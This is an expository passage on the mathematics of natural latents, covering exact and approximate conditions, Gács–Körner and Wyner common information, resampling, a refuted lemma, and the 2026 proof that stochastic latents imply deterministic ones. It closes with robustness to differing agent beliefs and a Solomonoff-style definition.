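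Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, find the blocks in a larger table by drawing a dot for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and a line between any two values that can occur together. A redundant variable must have the same value at both ends of every line, so it can't change within a connected group of dots. The largest redundant variable is the label of the connected group, which Yu and Tan call the common part. A natural latent has to be the largest redundant variable, so the common part is the only candidate, and it is a natural latent if it mediates.

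A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose the machine that prints the blue tickets tends to repeat itself, so that the probabilities in the blue block are 3/16 for two equal numbers and 1/16 for two different ones. The colour is still the common part, but the number on one blue ticket now helps predict the number on the other. One number gives 0.19 bits of information about the other in a blue pair and none in a red pair, so the colour has a mediation error of 0.094 bits, and this raffle has no exact natural latent.

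### Two posteriors that have to match

The last section showed that any exact natural latent is isomorphic to two posteriors, P[X2|X1] and P[X1|X2]. Each is the smallest summary of one observable that keeps all its information about the other. *Trimming the Independent Fat* (James, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2017) proves that replacing both observables with these summaries at once preserves all of their mutual information. If the observables are the past and future of a process, the summaries are its forward-time and reverse-time causal states.

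An exact natural latent exists if and only if the two posteriors are isomorphic to each other. When one exists, both posteriors are isomorphic to it, and therefore to each other.

To prove the converse, suppose each posterior is a function of the other. P[X2|X1] is a function of X1 by definition. It is also a function of P[X1|X2], and therefore of X2, so it is redundant. Like any lossless summary, it also mediates, so it is a natural latent.

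This gives a simple test for any table of probabilities. Rows that are proportional to each other lead to the same posterior for X2, so we merge them, and then we do the same with the columns. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the merged table has a single nonzero entry in each row and each column. The first raffle passes, because its table shrinks to two entries of 1/2 on the diagonal. With the repetitive blue machine, the blue rows are no longer proportional, so the blue block keeps all four of its entries and the table fails the test.

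Two flips of a coin with unknown bias also fail. If every bias is equally likely, the second flip matches the first with probability 2/3, so two heads and two tails each have probability 1/3 and the two mixed outcomes each have probability 1/6. P[X2|X1] carries the same information as the first flip, and P[X1|X2] carries the same information as the second. Since either flip leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the other, these two conditional distributions are far from isomorphic.

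Without a natural latent, there can be several minimal mediators. The first flip is one, because the only coarser summary is a constant, which doesn't mediate. The second flip is another for the same reason, and neither flip determines the other.

Two different mediators can also each have less entropy than a flip. Suppose Alice believes the coin comes from a bag in which a quarter of the coins have two heads and the rest land heads one-third of the time. The chance of two heads is then 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3, and the other outcomes also have the right probabilities. Her latent, the type of coin, has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Bob could instead believe that a quarter of the coins have two tails and the rest land heads two-thirds of the time. His latent has the same entropy as hers, but no relabelling turns one into the other, because her two-headed coin appears only when both flips are heads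 and his two-tailed coin only when both are tails.

### When every combination is possible

The two flips fail because every combination of their values has positive probability. In any such distribution, Yu and Tan's diagram is a single connected group, so every redundant variable is a constant. A constant mediates between the observables only if they are already independent. A distribution without zeros therefore has an exact natural latent only if its observables are independent, and that latent contains no information.

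Very little noise can remove the zeros. Suppose that in 1% of pairs, somebody replaces the second ticket of the first raffle with a random one. All sixteen combinations are now possible, so no exact natural latent exists any more. But the tickets still share 0.955 bits, down from 1, which is the figure *two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives for a single noisy bit.

The approximate latent barely changes. The colour of the first ticket still mediates exactly, and the second ticket leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about that colour. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, so the approximate conditions are the ones that matter in practice.

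### Two measures of common information

The Gács–Körner and Wyner measures, which the last section introduced, show how far a pair of observables is from having an exact natural latent. Let K be the Gács–Körner measure, which is the entropy of the common part U, and let C be Wyner's, which is the smallest value of I(X1,X2;W) for any mediator W. They always satisfy

K ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C.

The first inequality holds because each observable determines U, which means that

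I(X1;X2) = H(U) + I(X1;X2|U).

The gap between K and the mutual information is therefore the mediation error of the common part. For the second inequality, the chain rule for mutual information gives, for any mediator W,

I(X1,X2;W) = I(X1;X2) + I(X1;W|X2) + I(X2;W|X1).

The last two terms are the information about W that each observable adds when the other is already known. They are both zero only if each observable alone is as informative about W as the two together. So the gap between the mutual information and C is the smallest total redundancy error, in this looser sense, that any exact mediator can have.

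For the two flips, K is zero and the mutual information is 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits. Explicit formulas for C exist only in a few special cases, according to *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019), but Wyner solved this one. If two fair bits differ with probability a, then

C = 1 + h(a) − 2h(b), where b = (1 − √(1 − 2a))/2,

and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Here a is 1/3, so b is about 0.211 and C is about 0.43 bits. Wyner's best mediator is a coin that lands heads either 21% or 79% of the time, with equal probability. Other explanations of the flips contain more information about them:

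| Explanation | Information about the two flips |
|---|---|
| The coin lands heads 21% or 79% of the time | 0.430 bits |
| The coin has a bias between 0 and 1, all equally likely | 0.476 bits |
| A quarter of the coins have two heads | 0.541 bits |
| The second flip depends directly on the first | 1 bit |

Even the most economical explanation contains about five times as much information as the flips share.

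If an exact natural latent Λ exists, K and C are equal. Λ is redundant, so its entropy is at most K. It also mediates, so C is at most the information it has about the observables, which can't exceed its entropy. Together with the inequalities above, this gives

H(Λ) ≤ K ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C ≤ H(Λ),

so all of them are equal. Yu and Tan also give the converse: if the mutual information equals either K or C, the common part mediates, which makes it a natural latent.

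All three quantities can be computed from the two posteriors alone, as *Separable Computation of Information Measures* shows, so it is enough to work with the merged tables. These are the values for the examples so far, in bits:

| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tickets, blue numbers tend to repeat | 1 | 1.094 | 1.305 |
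| Two tickets, 1% random swaps | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Two flips of a coin with unknown bias | 0 | 0.082 | 0.430 |

With the random swaps, K drops to zero, while C stays within 0.04 bits of the mutual information. K depends heavily on which combinations are strictly impossible, so it is a poor guide to approximate latents.

Continuous quantities behave differently from the tickets. Suppose the observables are two instrument readings that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Then K is zero, and

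I(X1;X2) = ½ log₂ (1/(1 − ρ²)), C = ½ log₂ ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

Wyner's mediator contains log₂(1 + ρ) more bits than the readings share, and this gap approaches 1 bit as the readings become identical. At a correlation of 0.99, the readings share 2.83 bits and the mediator contains 3.82. Better instruments therefore don't remove the error. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* reports that an exact mediator has at least half a bit of redundancy error per reading in this limit. Allowing some error in both the mediation and redundancy conditions can reduce the larger error to about a fifth of a bit.

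### A gas, a die and a Markov chain

In one sense, every pair of observables has an approximate natural latent, because a constant satisfies the redundancy condition exactly and its mediation error equals the observables' mutual information. For the two flips, this error is only 0.082 bits. A small error is therefore impressive only if the mutual information is much larger than the error.

The temperature of a gas can meet this standard for two chunks of the gas. A cube of air a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 25 million molecules, and an agent could estimate room temperature from their speeds to within about 0.05 degrees. With ten molecules, the error would be almost 80 degrees. The chunks therefore have to be large enough as well as far enough apart. The latent also depends on what the agent doesn't know. If the agent is unsure of the pressure too, the natural latent is temperature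 and pressure together. If it already knows both, the chunks are nearly independent and a constant can serve as the latent.

The choice of observables matters. Suppose somebody rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, and every bias is equally likely initially. The bias mediates exactly, as it did for Carol's coin. But if each roll is a separate observable, redundancy fails badly, because one roll gives about 0.5 bits of information about the bias, while all 1,000 give nearly 18.

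Wentworth and Lorell also considered a weaker condition, under which any 999 rolls must give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. The die easily meets it, but their bound on the total error grows with the number of observables. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Each half gives about 15 of the 18 bits.

Grouping also helps with everyday categories. You can't infer the general properties of dogs from a single dog, which might have three legs, but you can estimate them from either of two random groups of 10,000 dogs.

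The remaining gap of about 2.5 bits doesn't shrink with more rolls. A die's bias consists of five independent numbers, and doubling the data makes the estimate of each more precise by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information per number. With a million rolls in each half, the second half would still add about 2.5 bits to what the first gives, but the gap would matter less because the information the halves share would grow from about 13 bits to about 40. The gap disappears only if the possible biases are few and distinct, as with dice A and B in the last section.

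The average frequencies can't replace the unknown bias as the latent, even though anyone can calculate them from the rolls, because they reveal the exact counts. If you know the counts and 999 of the rolls, you can work out the last one, so the rolls are no longer independent given the latent. Carol's two batches of 1,000 coin flips share about 3.9 bits, but about 5.1 bits given the exact total number of heads, so the total has a larger mediation error than a constant latent. A bias drawn at random from the posterior avoids the problem because its random error hides the last digits of the count.

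The third example is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Wentworth and Lorell suppose that one component of the state changes very slowly, while the rest soon becomes nearly independent of its past values. For instance, the state could be two fair bits, a slow one that flips with probability 1/100,000 at each step and a fast one that flips with probability 1/10. The observables are the first state and the state T steps later, and the latent is the slow bit's first value. The mediation error comes from the fast bit, and the redundancy error comes from the chance that the slow bit has changed.

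| Steps between the states | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 10 | 0.008 bits | 0.0015 bits |
| 20 | 0.0001 bits | 0.0027 bits |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.080 bits |
| 100,000 | Almost 0 | 0.987 bits |

The slow bit is a good natural latent at around 20 steps, but not after one step or after 100,000. This partly answers the 2023 reviewers' question of whether particular summaries are useful at distinct scales. In this chain they are, because the two bits change at very different speeds. If the state had many bits with a continuous range of speeds, there would be no clear gap between fast and slow bits, and at any timescale some bit would be only partly predictable from its starting value.

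### Finding a latent by resampling

In these examples, somebody proposed a latent and then checked it. Yu and Tan's diagram can find an exact latent without a guess, but it fails as soon as noise connects the groups. Wentworth and Lorell's alternative uses a single step of resampling:

1. For each observable, work out its distribution given the original values of all the others.
2. Draw a new value from each of these distributions.
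3. Use the complete list of new values, X′, as the latent.

Every draw depends only on the original values, so the errors can't build up as they do in repeated resampling. With three matching tickets from the small raffle, any two tickets determine the colour of the third, so the new tickets have the old colour and fresh random numbers, and X′ reveals only the colour of the original tickets. With three batches of 500 die rolls, you redraw the first batch by picking a bias from the posterior given the other two batches, then rolling a die with that bias 500 times.

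For X′, it is enough to check redundancy in the looser sense, because mediation then follows. With two observables, the new value X1′ comes from the distribution of X1 given X2. The pair (X1′, X2) therefore has the same joint distribution as (X1, X2), so X1′ is exactly as useful as X1 for predicting X2. Since X′ contains X1′, it must be at least as useful, which means that H(X2|X′) ≤ H(X2|X1). Subtracting H(X2|X1,X′) from both sides gives

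I(X1;X2|X′) ≤ I(X′;X2|X1).

The left-hand side is the mediation error of X′, and the right-hand side is the information about X′ that X1 lacks and X2 provides.

Wentworth and Lorell call X′ competitively optimal. This means that it may not be the best approximate natural latent, but its errors are at most a fixed multiple of the errors of any other. Suppose that some latent over three observables has a mediation error of ε₁ and a redundancy error of ε₂. The errors of X′ are then at most

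9ε₁ + 7ε₂.

If both errors of the other latent are 0.01 bits, those of X′ are at most 0.16 bits. The bound also means that if X′ has an error of 1.6 bits, no latent over those observables can have both errors below 0.1 bits. The proof needs at least three observables. A later lemma about resampling was meant to help with the case of two observables, but it is false.

Wentworth and Lorell tried the construction on 24 noisy measurements of a single number, where the typical error was half the typical size of the number. The number mediates exactly, but its redundancy error is 2.139 bits because one measurement gives that much less information about it than all 24 do. X′, which they computed by resampling, without using the number, had a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a redundancy error of 2.131 bits. Resampling therefore did about as well as using the number itself, although neither latent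 is very natural over single measurements. Splitting the measurements into two groups of twelve would reduce the number's redundancy error to 0.49 bits, close to the half-bit limit for continuous quantities.

The construction is hard to apply to a large system because it requires the distribution of every observable given all the others. X′ is also a complete set of simulated data, so someone who wants to know what the latent represents still has to separate the relevant information from the noise. Wentworth came to see the method mainly as a way to rule out better latents. He expected people would usually find a promising variable inside a model by other means and then test whether it meets the mediation and redundancy conditions.

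## Does it matter if the latent contains randomness?

The bias of Carol's coin mediates between her two batches of 1,000 flips, but the two batches together don't determine its exact value. The uniqueness theorem requires each observable to nearly determine the latent, so it doesn't apply to the bias. Most latents in Bayesian models are like this, because data narrow down an unknown quantity without determining it exactly.

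Wentworth and Lorell's original definition of a natural latent did allow for randomness. They call latents that meet it stochastic, and latents that meet the stricter definition deterministic. Both definitions have the same mediation condition:

| Condition | Stochastic natural latent | Deterministic natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X1;X2\|Λ) ≤ ε | I(X1;X2\|Λ) ≤ ε |
| Redundancy, given X1 | I(Λ;X2\|X1) ≤ ε | H(Λ\|X1) ≤ ε |
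| Redundancy, given X2 | I(Λ;X1\|X2) ≤ ε | H(Λ\|X2) ≤ ε |

The looser redundancy condition says that someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. The two kinds of error are related by

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

The last term is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing both observables. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one, but some stochastic ones are not deterministic. For Carol's bias, the looser redundancy errors are about 0.5 bits each, while the stricter ones are infinite because the bias has infinitely many digits and the flips reveal only the first few.

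### A latent with a die roll in it

Suppose Carol adds the roll of an unrelated die to her latent. The new latent still mediates, and neither batch gives any information about the die, so all three stochastic errors stay the same. But the new latent contains 2.585 bits that the old one doesn't, so the two are not isomorphic.

Natural latents are still unique in a weaker sense. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains that all approximate natural latents over the same observables contain approximately the same information about those observables. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* adds that, in the exact case, you can compute one latent from another plus independent noise. For example, someone who knows only the bias can produce a latent with the right statistics by rolling their own die, although the roll won't match Carol's.

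Even this needs an assumption about how the agents' latents are related. Suppose Bob's latent includes a fair coin flip of his own, and Alice's latent records whether his flip matches Carol's first one. Alice's record alone gives no information about Carol's flips, so it meets the looser redundancy condition, but combined with Bob's latent it reveals Carol's first flip. Wentworth and Lorell exclude such cases by redrawing a latent from its distribution given the observables, which removes any link between the two agents' latents that doesn't go through the observables. They later called their first paper on the subject mediocre, mainly because the stochastic definition meant all its results needed an "ugly and confusing caveat".

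A standard form removes irrelevant noise from the latent by replacing each value with the probabilities it gives to the observables. If the latent contains a coin's bias and an unrelated die roll, a bias of 0.7 with a roll of three gives the flips the same probabilities as a bias of 0.7 with a roll of five. The standard form therefore merges the two values, which removes the roll. This is the minimal map theorem again, with the latent as the data and the observables as the target.

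However, the standard form treats biases of 0.7 and 0.7001 as different because they give the flips slightly different probabilities, even though 1,000 flips are too few to tell them apart. It removes noise unrelated to the observables but keeps digits of the bias that can't be determined from so few observables.

A deterministic natural latent can't contain the die roll, because the roll would add 2.585 bits to both of its redundancy errors. Two such latents are approximately isomorphic, with no need for a standard form or any assumption about how they are related.

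### Rounding off the noise

Carol could replace the bias with something coarser that either batch alone nearly determines. For example, she could divide the possible shares of heads into bands and use the band that the first batch falls into. If the bands are wide, both batches usually fall into the same one, but knowing which one leaves much of their connection unexplained. Narrower bands explain more, but the batches often fall into different ones.

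This table gives approximate errors in bits under the stricter conditions. The first batch determines all of these latents, so the only redundancy error comes from the second batch.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Which side came up more often | 2.9 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| The share of heads, in 20 bands | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| The exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

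The bias has a total error of about 1 bit under the looser conditions, so 20 bands do almost as well under the stricter ones. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that, in general, whenever a stochastic natural latent has small errors, a deterministic one exists whose errors are at most a modest multiple of them. If so, the uniqueness theorem would be relevant to Bayesian models in general, because a model with a stochastic latent would always have a nearly deterministic counterpart.

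### The proof of August 2025

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They wanted a bound of around two or three times the original error, and it had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. On 22 August they announced a proof of their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a factor of about nine. It had three steps:

1. Redraw the latent from its distribution given the second observable alone. One redundancy condition then holds exactly, and a lemma was supposed to show that the other errors grow at most ninefold.
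2. Adjust the latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another.
3. Merge any values of the latent that can occur with the same value of the second observable. After step 2, merging them doesn't increase any error, and the result is a function of the second observable.

In a commenter's example, the temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, you learn almost as much from either one as from both, although you still don't know the exact temperature. The proof would merge the temperatures into two groups, according to whether the mirror fogs up.

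### The lemma that failed

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in the lemma behind step 1 of the proof. The lemma comes from Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

The lemma's proof starts by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time, at random. If the latent survives with probability p, all its redundancy errors are multiplied by p, so it seems enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors. For these, the proof replaces the KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance,

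2 Σ (√P − √Q)².

Unlike the KL divergence, the Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality. The proof uses this to bound the distance to the redrawn latent by the sum of three distances, each at most √(ε/2). The sum is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

But the approximation is good only if the ratio P/Q is close to 1, and adding blanks doesn't change that ratio. If one probability is 100 times the other, the true divergence is still about 2.2 times the approximation even as both probabilities shrink towards zero. With more extreme ratios, the approximation is even worse.

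The lemma itself fails in a small example. Suppose two alarms ring together on one night in a million, and each rings alone on one night in 10 million. A light comes on 1% of the time when both alarms ring, and never otherwise. If the light is the latent, each redundancy error is about 1.4 billionths of a bit.

Now redraw the light using only the second alarm. It comes on after 0.9% of that alarm's rings, including some when the first alarm is silent. To someone who knows only that the first alarm is silent, the light has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of coming on. Hearing the second alarm makes that 10 million times more likely. The redundancy error rises to about 22 billionths of a bit, 16 times the original and well above the promised factor of nine. The rarer the alarms, the larger the factor, and it has no upper limit. (The lemma assumes that every combination has a positive probability,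 but replacing the zeros with tiny enough numbers barely changes these figures.)

Wentworth and Lorell confirmed the flaw and estimated a more than 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory. They proved a related result, but it wasn't enough to repair the proof. If you redraw the latent from one observable and then redraw it again via the other, the final distribution's divergence from the original is at most the sum of the two redundancy errors. The bound holds for the alarms because the divergence weights each outcome by its original probability, and originally the light never came on when an alarm was silent.

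The uniqueness theorem doesn't use the lemma, so it was unaffected. It was still uncertain how many of the latents in ordinary models have a counterpart to which the theorem applies.

### The search for a counterexample

Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove or refute the conjecture themselves. In January 2026 they reported a numerical search that compared the best stochastic latent with the best deterministic one for many pairs of observables. The largest ratio they found between the two latents' total errors was about 1.82.

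This ratio occurs when the observables are two fair bits that differ 11% of the time. A constant latent has 0.5 bits of mediation error, and a copy of one of the bits has 0.5 bits of redundancy error. The best stochastic latent takes the bits' common value 95% of the time when they agree, and is a fair coin flip when they disagree. Its three errors add up to 0.275 bits.

For two fair bits, Harwood and Gillen had an almost complete proof that the maximum ratio is 1.82. A search over observables with three values each found ratios up to about 1.79, apart from a few larger ones caused by optimiser failures. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but larger observables are harder to search because the optimiser gets stuck more often.

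Their main idea for a general proof was to use three latents that are always available, a constant and a copy of each observable. The conjecture would follow if the best of these three always had errors at most a fixed multiple of those of any stochastic latent. The two-colour raffle from the last section shows that this can't work in general, because a constant and a copy of either ticket each have a total error of 1 bit, while the colour has none.

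### The proof of August 2026

Lorell published a proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models. For any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, it shows that some function Δ of the observables satisfies

I(X1;X2|Δ) + H(Δ|X1) + H(Δ|X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ],

with C = 1771. The constant is the same however many values the observables have.

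The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lorell gave no version in prose. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean and then used Lorell's proof to prove that version too, so a mistake in the statement is unlikely. But the proof gives no practical way to construct Δ and little insight into why the theorem is true. A later version relies on maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of one observable can have with any function of the other.

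Others soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. The theorem now also covers more than two observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

### Why the theorem adds up the errors

Controlling each error separately would be more useful. For example, one might want a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. This cannot be guaranteed, because a stochastic latent can use an independent coin to mix two other latents.

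Suppose the record of the coin flip is wrong 10% of the time, and the latent copies the flip with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. The latent's mediation error is 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors total only 0.0047 bits. A constant's mediation error is 0.531 bits, slightly too high to qualify. Every non-constant function of the flip and the record has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits, 100 times the latent's. If the latent copies the flip one time in a million, the factor is a million.

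This difference barely shows in the total error, which is 0.530 bits for the mixture and 0.531 for the constant. Changing the odds of the coin lets a stochastic latent reach any compromise between a constant and a copy, while a deterministic latent has only a few options. The problem also disappears if the deterministic latent is allowed a fixed amount of extra mediation error, however small, because a constant then qualifies once copying is rare enough. The example doesn't settle whether each error can be kept within a fixed multiple of its original value.

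### How large is the price?

The theorem is informative only if its bound is lower than the observables' mutual information, because a constant latent already has an error no larger than that. For the die from the last section, with a million rolls in each half, the mutual information is about 40 bits and the bias has a total error of about 5 bits. With C = 96, the bound is 480 bits, so the theorem is uninformative for one of the theory's standard examples. With C = 2, the bound would be 10 bits.

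For normally distributed quantities, the true price seems to be close to 2. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* starts from an identity that extends the last section's formula for exact mediators to any latent:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The left-hand side is the total redundancy error in the looser sense. For a given mediation error, reducing it means finding the latent with the least information about the observables. Earlier work had solved that problem for two normal readings with correlation ρ. If the mediation error is m bits, the larger redundancy error is at least

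½ log₂ ((1 + ρ)/(1 + τ)),

where τ is the correlation at which two normal readings share exactly m bits. For ρ = 0.8, perfect mediation requires redundancy errors of 0.42 bits per reading. Accepting a mediation error of just 0.05 bits reduces them to 0.26.

For nearly identical readings, the formula gives a minimum total error of about 0.62 bits for a stochastic latent. Rounding one reading to a grid with spacing about 3.6 times the typical difference between the readings gives a deterministic latent with a total error of about 1.25 bits. Removing the randomness therefore increases the minimum total error by at most a factor of about two in this case. This result doesn't extend to all distributions, and according to the post, its methods settle the conjecture only for the normal case.

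### Is there a largest redundant variable?

On 6 May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a stronger conjecture, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. They considered all variables that are approximately redundant in the looser sense, without requiring mediation. They conjectured that one of these variables always contains nearly all the information about the observables that any of the others does, and that the observables nearly determine it. In the exact case, this variable is the common part. A proof with good enough bounds would also have settled the original conjecture.

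A commenter proposed a counterexample with many independent pairs of noisy bits. Suppose each pair is a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 1% of the time. The first bit of any pair is approximately redundant, with an error of 0.08 bits. The largest redundant variable would have to contain most of the information in every pair's first bit. If it copied the first bits of 1,000 pairs, its error would be about 81 bits, and the error would grow without limit as more pairs were added.

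The commenter didn't rule out a cleverer variable that avoids this, but the argument looks sound. As *two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains, a variable with no redundancy error can contain only information from the common part, and a noisy pair has no common part. Each pair that the variable describes must therefore add some error, and these errors add up because the pairs are independent. This objection doesn't apply to the original conjecture, because a natural latent must also mediate. A stochastic latent that explained all 1,000 pairs would have large errors too, so the theorem would allow large errors in the deterministic one.

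## What must the two agents already agree on?

Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have converged on exactly the same probabilities for the observables and that they divide the world into observables in the same way. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the bolder claim that very different minds arrive at the same summaries. For this to follow from the theorem, minds with different senses, goals and computing power would also have to care about the same observables.

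### Almost the same predictions

Real agents rarely agree exactly. When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, they began to make new predictions, but most people would say they were still thinking about the same substance. A theorem that allowed for small differences between agents would therefore be more useful. However, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth and Lorell published in June 2024, shows that Alice's and Bob's natural latents can differ substantially in the information they contain even when their distributions are close in KL divergence.

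Their example is a channel that carries a million bits at a time. X1 is the input, with every string equally likely, and X2 is the output. A working channel copies the input exactly, while a broken one produces random bits that have nothing to do with it. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and gives a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to its being broken. Bob is equally certain that it is broken. If P₀ is the distribution for a working channel and Q₀ the one for a broken channel, Alice's distribution P and Bob's distribution Q are

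P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀.

Alice expects the input and output to match, and she gives each matching pair a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Bob expects a match only if the channel works, which he thinks is unlikely, so he gives the same pair a probability 2⁵⁰ times lower. The divergence D(P‖Q) is therefore about 50 bits. For pairs that don't match, Alice's probability is lower than Bob's by the same factor, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits.

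Alice can use the input as her latent. It mediates exactly, and it can be recovered from the output unless the channel is broken. Her only error is in the redundancy condition for the output, about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or less than a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which satisfies redundancy exactly. Its mediation error is the mutual information he expects between input and output, also less than a billionth of a bit. Both latents are natural to an excellent approximation, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

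For an N-bit channel and a mixing probability of 2^(−M), the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N/2^M bits, and the latents differ by N bits. The latents can therefore differ by exponentially more than the divergence while the errors stay small.

The problem remains even when the divergence is far smaller than fifty bits. Suppose the channel is on only once in a thousand times, and both ends show whether it is on. The divergence falls to 0.05 bits. Alice's latent records whether the channel is on and, if so, the input, while Bob's records only whether it is on. Both latents are still natural, and they differ by 1,000 bits on average.

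The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out because it compares latents under a single distribution. Under Alice's distribution, Bob's constant has a mediation error of about a million bits, so the theorem is consistent with the constant containing none of the information in her latent.

### Is this sensitivity a fault?

One commenter on the post thought that small updates should sometimes change an agent's concepts drastically. Suppose neuroscientists have two rival theories of how to predict brain activity, and a short paper reports an experiment that decides between them. The paper contains few bits compared with a description of a brain, but it could still change how its readers divide the brain into parts. Another commenter expected such abrupt changes, like phase changes in a substance, but hoped they would be rare.

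Alice and Bob could also settle their disagreement by using the channel. If the first 100 bits of a transmission match, the evidence favours a working channel by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Bob started with odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 against, so he ends at about 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favour, where Alice started. This helps less when the agents disagree about something they can't test.

A third suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep a separate model of each possibility and assign a probability to each, rather than look for one latent that covers both. Alice and Bob would then have the same two models, each with its own latent, and would disagree only about the probabilities.

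### Choosing a more robust latent

The resampling construction gives Alice and Bob latents that are more alike. Each agent redraws the input given the output and the output given the input, and uses the redrawn pair X′ as the latent. Alice's redrawn values are nearly always copies of the originals. Bob's are nearly always random noise, but each has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being a copy.

In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. For n observables, it is

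E[ D( P[X′|X] ‖ Q[X′|X] ) ] ≤ n · D(P‖Q),

where E is the average over the values of X that Alice expects. To see why, note that X′ consists of n independent draws, so the left-hand side is a sum of n terms. Each term measures how much the agents disagree about one observable given all the others, which can't exceed their disagreement about all the observables together.

For the channel, the limit is 2 × 50 = 100 bits. The actual difference is also about 100 bits, because the agents agree about the input and the output separately and disagree only about how the two are related. Wentworth and Lorell interpret this as agreement, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the latent implies about the observables. This agreement is much weaker than isomorphism, because the agents still disagree about which values are likely, and their latents differ by about a million bits in how much they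 reveal. The factor of n also makes the bound poor for large systems, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre.

Another repair requires the latent to stay natural when the agent changes the probabilities it assigns to the possibilities. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, from August 2024, considers a mixture of several distributions and a latent with a fixed P(Λ|X). If the latent is natural under the mixture, and small changes in the weights have no first-order effect on its errors, then its error under each distribution is at most its error under the mixture divided by that distribution's weight. For example, if the weights are 90% and 10% and the error under the mixture is 0.01 bits, the errors under the two distributions are at most about 0.011 and 0.1 bits.

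Alice's and Bob's original latents fail this test badly. The mediation error of Bob's constant rises by about 10,000 bits for every percentage point of probability he moves to "the channel works". The redundancy error of Alice's latent rises just as fast if she moves probability away from "the channel works".

The post also considers a simpler requirement, that the errors stay below a fixed limit for all weights. One latent comes close to meeting it for the channel. This latent equals the input if the input and output match, and otherwise takes the value "no match". Someone who sees only one end of the channel is unsure only whether there was a match, so each redundancy error is at most 1 bit whatever the weights are. The mediation error is negligible. With Alice's or Bob's actual probabilities, each redundancy error is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, so this latent is far more natural than the ones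 they started with.

Alice and Bob could therefore both use this latent, even though they disagree almost completely about what value it will take. Each agent's original latent left out the possibility that the agent thought unlikely. However, the theorem about mixtures assumes that a robust latent exists and doesn't show when one does, and a mixture of two arbitrary distributions may not have one.

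### Replacing probabilities with programs

A more radical fix is to remove the shared distribution. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* does this by defining natural latents in terms of the length of computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

In this version, the observables are strings of bits x₁, …, xₙ, and the latent is another string, Λ. A fixed machine must be able to reproduce each xᵢ from Λ and an extra string φᵢ, which contains the details specific to xᵢ. The two conditions become:

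- **Mediation:** Λ and all the extra strings together are almost as short as possible for reproducing all the data.
- **Redundancy:** for each xᵢ, Λ and one extra string are together almost as short as possible for reproducing xᵢ alone.

For example, suppose two files begin with the same 1,000 random bits, and each then continues with 500 random bits of its own. Ignoring small overheads, the shortest description of both files takes 2,000 bits, and the shortest description of either one takes 1,500. This table shows the lengths for three possible latents:

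| Latent | Bits to describe both files | Bits to describe the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the shared bits | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| All the shared bits | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| The whole first file | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Only the full set of shared bits satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Keeping only half of them fails mediation, because each extra string then has to repeat the other half. Keeping the whole first file fails redundancy, because 500 of its bits don't help describe the second file.

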